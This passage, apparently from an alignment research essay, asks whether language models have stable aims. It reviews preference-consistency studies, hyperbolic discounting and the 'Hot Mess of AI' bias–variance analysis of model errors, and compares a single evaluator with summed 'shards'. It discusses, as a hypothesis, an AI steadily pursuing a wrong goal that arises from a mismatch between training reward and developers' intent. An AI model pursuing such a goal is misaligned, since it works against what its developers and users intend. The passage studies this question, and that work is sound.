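A shard theorist would want to know whether a model's preferences change with context, but some of the methods remove part of the context before measuring consistency. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair of options in both orders and combined the answers. Wang and colleagues found that several models strongly favoured an option because of its position, and corrected for this. Both steps are sensible ways to find a model's overall preferences, but they would hide much of the inconsistency in a model that switched its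 choice whenever the options changed places.

Preferences that are consistent at one time may still conflict with later ones. Mazeika and colleagues asked models to choose between $1,000 now and other amounts up to five years later. GPT-4o's answers closely fitted a hyperbolic curve, in which a reward's value falls steeply with delay at first and then more slowly. The curve fitted larger models better than smaller ones. People also tend to discount the future this way, which can make them change their minds as time passes.

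Suppose an agent values a sum of money at the amount divided by (1 + t), where t is the delay in months. Today it prefers $150 in twelve months to $100 in ten, because 150/13 is about 11.5 and 100/11 is about 9.1. Ten months later, the $100 is available immediately, so the agent values it at 100, while the $150 is still two months away and valued at 50. The agent now takes the $100. Mazeika and colleagues measured the discount curve from a single starting point, so their experiment doesn't establish that the models would reverse their choices this way. But the result is a reason not to treat a low rate of preference cycles as evidence of stable aims.

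### Systematic errors and scattered ones

Another way to look for consistent aims is to study failures. An AI that pursues the wrong goal should fail in the same direction each time, while one without stable aims might fail differently on every attempt. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this by giving models the same tasks many times and dividing their errors into two parts:

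error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance is the scatter around the average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has a squared error of 16, all of it from bias, so its incoherence is 0. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has the same squared error, but its average is 10, so all of the error comes from variance and its incoherence is 1. A model that alternates between 10 and 14 has an average of 12, so bias and variance contribute 4 each and its incoherence is 0.5. The experiments mostly used a version of this calculation for multiple-choice answers.

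The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, programming and questions about AI safety. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. This was partly because hard questions need more reasoning. But even on the same question, attempts of above-average length were more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

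Model size had a mixed effect. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy questions became more systematic. On the hardest questions, incoherence tended to rise, but the trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small transformers to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger versions got closer, but their bias shrank faster than their variance, which suggests that they learned where to go sooner than they learned to move there consistently.

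Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The evidence is limited. Bias can be measured only where a right answer exists, so most of the tests excluded open-ended goals, and the researchers believe their tasks involved little mismatch between what training rewarded and what developers wanted. Where such a mismatch exists, they expect that bias could come to dominate as models improve. Variance can also be partly corrected, and when they averaged several answers from o4-mini, it fell in proportion to the number of answers. The models they tested date from 2025. The best agents now complete work that takes a person more than a day, so they must already recover from many of their random mistakes.

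Error-incoherence is also a poor measure of whether an agent has one set of aims. The person choosing between the visit, the swim and the bakery always makes the same choice from a given pair, so their choices have no variance, even though they form a cycle. A chess player who wants only to win, on the other hand, may blunder in a different way in every game.

### What could lie behind a consistent ranking

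A model whose choices never form a cycle might contain a single evaluator, a circuit that scores every option by one standard, but its choices could also come from adding up the bids of several shards. The Saturday person's friendship shard favors the visit, the cake shard the bakery and the exercise shard the swim. With fixed weights, the sum of their bids ranks the three plans consistently, even though no single shard contains that ranking.

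Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's internal activity, and in larger models the probes did nearly as well as utilities fitted directly to the models' choices. This shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the model has combined it, because a linear probe is itself a weighted sum. If friendship, cake and exercise each had a separate signal, the probe could add them up and recover the ranking even if no circuit in the model did so.

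Editing the activity would be more informative, as it was with the Sokoban network. Removing the exercise shard from the fixed-weight example leaves scores of 5 for the bakery, 3 for the visit and 0 for the swim. The person still ranks the options consistently, but exercise no longer affects the ranking. Damaging a single evaluator would more likely disturb choices of every kind, including those unrelated to exercise.
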